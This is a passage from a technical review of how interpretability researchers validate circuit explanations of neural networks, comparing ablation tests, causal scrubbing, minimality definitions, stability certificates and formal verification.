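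The easiest way to fake such a result is to shift the circuit's output towards the repeated name, which makes the circuit get close cases wrong whether or not the model does. Zhang and colleagues tested a shift that lost as many correct answers as adding the heads did. It reproduced only 20.4% of the model's errors, so the added heads were doing something more specific than shifting the output.

Part of what the added heads do depends on the object being given. The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had missed. In 107 of these, replacing what the added heads read from the object word, for example by changing "bone" to "snack", restored the right answer. This fits the earlier suspicion that the object affects the choice of name through components that the hand-made circuit leaves out.

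The test only works on tasks where the model makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues left out the greater-than task because earlier work had found no errors in the model's top answers.

### Activations inside the circuit

Computing a faithfulness score already involves running the model both intact and ablated. Saving each component's activations from both runs lets researchers check whether the circuit's parts behave the same way in the ablated model as in the intact one. This comparison revealed the nodes that changed roles in the pruned weight-sparse circuits and the head that had lost its attention pattern.

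Raw differences can mislead because ablation often shifts a component's baseline without changing what it responds to. Such shifts don't affect the correlation across prompts, but neither do changes in scale. If a component's activations on three prompts are 2, 4 and 6 in the intact model and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in the circuit, the correlation is perfect although the signal is ten times weaker. A circuit that relies on normalisation to amplify its signal could produce this pattern, so the researcher should also report the ratio of the activation sizes.

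A search could raise this score by keeping more of the components that feed into the circuit, since the whole model matches itself perfectly. Adding the comparison to the search objective would therefore probably produce larger circuits. It would discourage circuits whose components play different roles than they do in the whole model, but it would not discourage leaving out a parallel route, because the comparison covers only components in the circuit.

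### Ablating part of the complement

The standard test ablates everything outside the circuit at once, so it misses discarded components whose effects cancel each other out. Keeping the circuit intact and ablating random subsets of the rest can expose these components.

Research on parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weights into simpler pieces, uses this idea in training. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, train a function to estimate how important each piece is for the current input, from 0 to 1. They then multiply each piece by

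m = g + (1 − g) · r

where g is the estimated importance and r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays fully on, and a piece with g = 0 can end up anywhere between off and on. Training penalises both high values of g and any change in the model's output, so a piece can get a low g only if the model tolerates many different partial ablations of it. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models they tried.

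Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give an extreme example of what complete ablation can miss. Their example has a separate component for every input in the dataset, with weights chosen to reproduce the model's output on that input. For each input, all the other components are labelled unimportant. With those switched off, this lookup table matches the model perfectly, even though it was made without looking inside the model. Partial ablation reveals the problem because the components for other inputs are not fully switched off and interfere with the output.

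Random subsets can still miss the most damaging combinations. The 2026 method therefore adds an adversary, which uses gradient ascent to find the values of r that change the output most. The adversary can only touch pieces that the decomposition calls unimportant. Applied to a language model with 67 million parameters, the decomposition did well under random ablation, with a prediction loss of 2.84 compared with 2.71 for the original model. The adversary did far more damage:

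| Steps of attack | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

An unrestricted adversary would reject good explanations too. Suppose 100 components play no real part in a task, but on any given prompt half of them happen to add 0.1 each to the logit difference and the other half subtract 0.1 each. Ablating a random half typically changes the total by about 0.5. An adversary can remove the 50 that add, which lowers the total by 5 and changes the answer if the model's logit difference was 4.

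The remedy is to stop the adversary from tailoring its choices to one prompt. In the evaluation above, it had to choose a single value of r for each piece across a batch of 128 texts. If the accidental contributions point in different directions on different texts, removing the same components on every text does much less harm. The adversary can still expose components that consistently cancel each other out.

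How much robustness to require is an open question. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest considering which ablations a researcher would realistically perform and which inputs matter. They think it very unlikely that earlier learned masks would survive an adversarial test, but they didn't test any.

An adversarial objective has a clear advantage over a fixed test because the attack changes as the explanation does. But it protects mainly against attacks of the strength used in training, so the final test should run the attack for more steps than training did and from a different starting point. The objective also misses a redundant route that the circuit leaves out, because ablating that route doesn't change the answer.

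### Causal scrubbing

None of these tests checks a description of what the components do. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed in 2022, was designed for that. The researcher states what information each component carries, then swaps in activations from other prompts that agree on that information. Suppose the claim is that a head's output depends only on whether the recipient's name comes first or second:

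1. Take a prompt in which the recipient's name comes first.
2. Replace the head's output with its output on a random prompt that has different names and objects, but in which the recipient's name also comes first.
3. Do the same throughout the explanation, using a separately chosen prompt for each input that a component reads.
4. Give everything outside the explanation activations from unrelated prompts, and measure how much of the model's performance survives.

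If the description is right, the swaps should do little harm. Gao's team acknowledged that their weight-sparse circuits don't fully meet this standard.

Some false descriptions still pass. A very vague description, such as one claiming that a head depends on the entire prompt, passes because it permits swaps only between identical prompts. Two descriptions that permit the same swaps get the same score. For example, the right and wrong rules for the pronoun circuits agree on every opposite-gender prompt, so scrubbing on those prompts can't distinguish them.

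Errors can also cancel. Suppose a false claim raises the loss by 0.2, but the swaps also disable a head that normally makes the right answer less likely, which lowers the loss by 0.2. The average loss stays the same, so the false claim passes the test. Comparing each prompt's output with the intact model's reduces this risk.

Distributed alignment search optimises a similar test, and it can make almost any algorithm fit if the translation is flexible enough, so that flexibility needs a limit. A search over written descriptions would likewise need a limit on how detailed they can be, as well as a separate set of prompts for the final test.

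### Necessity, backups and minimality

A researcher can test whether a model can produce a behaviour without a circuit by ablating the circuit and searching the rest of the model for a replacement. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* removed the full circuit from each of four models and ran EAP-IG again on the remaining edges. The best replacement recovered less than 0.1% of the behaviour in every model. When the study removed only the 20 highest-ranked edges, the best replacements recovered 1.6% to 5.6%.

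The second search had little chance of doing better. With those 20 edges ablated, the rest of the model recovered only 1.4% to 5.6%. A circuit chosen from that remainder can recover more only by leaving out parts that work against the behaviour.

A backup may also share an input connection with the original circuit. The connection from the input to the first MLP was among the most important in these models, and cutting it could disable both routes. According to the study, the test doesn't rule out redundancy spread across many components. Keeping such shared connections and removing only the rest of the circuit would be a fairer test for a backup. Penalising reused edges instead of removing them, as Chen and colleagues did on IOI, would be even less disruptive.

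An objective that rewards the damage done by ablating the circuit would favour shared connections, whether or not they are specific to the task.

The tests of completeness and minimality that Wang and colleagues proposed also have problems. Niels and Iván, two researchers in the MATS mentoring programme, describe a model in which node A does the whole task. Two other nodes always output 1 and −1, which cancel. Under zero ablation, the circuit containing all three nodes is faithful, complete and minimal, because removing only one of the constant nodes makes the answer wrong. The circuit containing only A also passes all three tests.

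The circuit with A and only one of the constants fails the completeness test, and removing that constant makes it complete. If the two constants are merged into a single node, the three-node circuit is no longer minimal, because removing the merged node does no harm. Whether a circuit is minimal can therefore depend on how finely the researcher divides the model. Mean or resample ablation would avoid the problem in this example, since replacing a constant with itself changes nothing.

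In their other example, node B1 does part of a task and suppresses a backup, B2, which takes over only if someone ablates B1. The circuit with A and B1 contains everything the intact model uses, but it fails the completeness test because it lacks B2. Completeness in this sense covers what the model would do after damage, which helps predict the effect of an edit but goes beyond describing normal operation.

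Testing groups of components fixes some of these problems. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish several strengths of minimality with a small Boolean network. Its output is the XOR of six components:

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, 0

Most of these cancel, so the output is simply x₂. They then compare three circuits that all give the right output:

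- **The first three components.** Removing any one breaks the circuit, but removing the second and third together leaves a circuit that works.
- **The second and fourth components.** No component or group can go, so this circuit passes the stricter test.
- **The first component alone.** This is the smallest circuit that works.

The intact network computes all six components, so even the strictest definition of minimality identifies the shortest way to get the right output, which may not be the way the network gets it.

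### What a statistical test can establish

In 2024, Shi and colleagues proposed a set of hypothesis tests for circuits. One checks whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour by counting the prompts on which the circuit does better than the full model. If the two are equivalent, each should do better on about half the prompts, so a clear departure from half is evidence against the circuit. Other tests compare the circuit with random ones, check whether the rest of the model still tracks the original behaviour after the circuit is removed, and look for unnecessary edges.

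Passing the first test is weak evidence of a match. A circuit that is far too confident on half of the prompts and not nearly confident enough on the other half also wins half the time. The test also starts by assuming equivalence, so with a small sample it may fail to reject a poor circuit. A search that tries many circuits until one passes has more chances to accept a poor one this way.

### Certificates of stability

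Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the problem that a slightly different set of prompts can produce a different circuit. Their method works with any search:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the search on what is left.
2. Repeat this many times, and record how often each component appears in the result.
3. Include a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise make no decision.

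For every component with a definite decision, they prove that the decision stays the same after any r changes to the dataset, where a change means adding, deleting or replacing one example. The guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, and

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. If the dataset has 1,000 prompts, each run of the search uses only about 100 of them, and the certificate gives an exact guarantee for changes to any five, a small part of the dataset. Raising τ can't increase r beyond 6 at this deletion rate.

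The certificate also doesn't measure faithfulness. A search that ignored the prompts and always returned the first 100 edges would get a perfect certificate. Conversely, the method can leave real but redundant routes undecided, much as a majority vote over runs can discard them.

The certified circuits performed well in other ways. They were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones, and in language models they used up to 80% fewer edges with similar or better accuracy. In an image classifier, certification kept neurons that respond to a crocodile's teeth and dropped unstable ones that respond to birds. This made the circuit better at recognising crocodiles, but if the classifier uses nearby birds as evidence of a crocodile, a circuit without the bird neurons describes the classifier less well.

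### Formal proofs

A sampled test can't rule out failures between the samples. Hadad and colleagues remove that gap for small image classifiers. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network, then use a verification program to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. They prove two kinds of statement:

- **Robustness to inputs.** For every image within a small distance of the listed ones, the circuit's output stays within the tolerance, with the complement fixed at chosen values.
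- **Robustness to replacement values.** For each listed image, the circuit's output stays within the tolerance whatever values the complement takes, provided that some image in a chosen region could produce them.

Circuits chosen by testing sampled images met the first standard in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits chosen with proofs met it every time and were only slightly larger. Searching with proofs took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling. Circuits chosen with zero or mean ablation met the second standard in 33% to 63% of cases. The slowest searches with proofs for that standard averaged about 90 minutes.

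Unlike the result of any other check, a proved statement can't be inflated by selection, because it remains true however many candidates a search tries. Optimisation pressure can exploit only what the statement leaves out. The statement covers only the circuit's outputs, within a stated region and under stated replacements, so the circuit could still reach those outputs differently from the intact network.

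Hadad and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, the combined guarantee holds for every larger circuit that contains the proved one. Ablating part of the complement tests this same requirement by sampling. But one of these conditions is that every mixture of activations from different inputs must be one that a single input could produce. A network in which two varying components always cancel doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem doesn't cover the case where the requirement matters most. Current verification programs also can't handle the largest models.

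### The checks compared

| Check | Has it caught a bad explanation in a published case? | Can a search optimise it? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that separate rival rules | Yes, pruned pronoun circuits that followed the wrong rule | Yes, so other prompts are needed for the final test | A few runs, plus the work of thinking of rivals |
| Worst-case prompts | Yes, the IOI and documentation circuits | Probably, but a fixed list is easy to fit | About 1,000 prompts for a bound on the 99th percentile |
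| The model's own mistakes | Yes, all four kinds of IOI circuit | Yes, and a dedicated search improved results on new prompts | On IOI, more than 100 prompts for each error found |
| Activations inside the circuit | Yes, nodes that changed roles after pruning | Yes, probably at the price of larger circuits | Almost nothing beyond the original score |
| Random subsets of the complement | Not for an ordinary circuit, but it helps to find known mechanisms in toy models | Yes, parameter decomposition trains on it | One run per subset |
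| Adversarial subsets | Yes, a decomposition that had done well under random ablation | Yes, but stronger attacks still succeed | Tens to hundreds of gradient steps |
| Causal scrubbing | Partly, it showed that weight-sparse circuits were not fully faithful | Yes, through vague descriptions or flexible translations | Many runs, plus a precise description |
| Completeness | Yes, the naive IOI circuit | Yes, but constants that cancel can still pass | Many subsets, and all of them for an exact answer |
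| Search for a backup | Not in the animacy study, where it found none | Yes, by including a connection that everything needs | A second full search |
| Hypothesis tests | They separate circuits to varying degrees | Yes, by trying circuits until one passes | Enough prompts to detect a real difference |
| Certificate of stability | It removed unstable parts, but doesn't test faithfulness | Yes, by returning the same circuit whatever the prompts | The same search, repeated many times |
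| Formal proof | Yes, most circuits chosen by sampling failed | Yes, and the proved statement stays true | Minutes to hours for a small image classifier |
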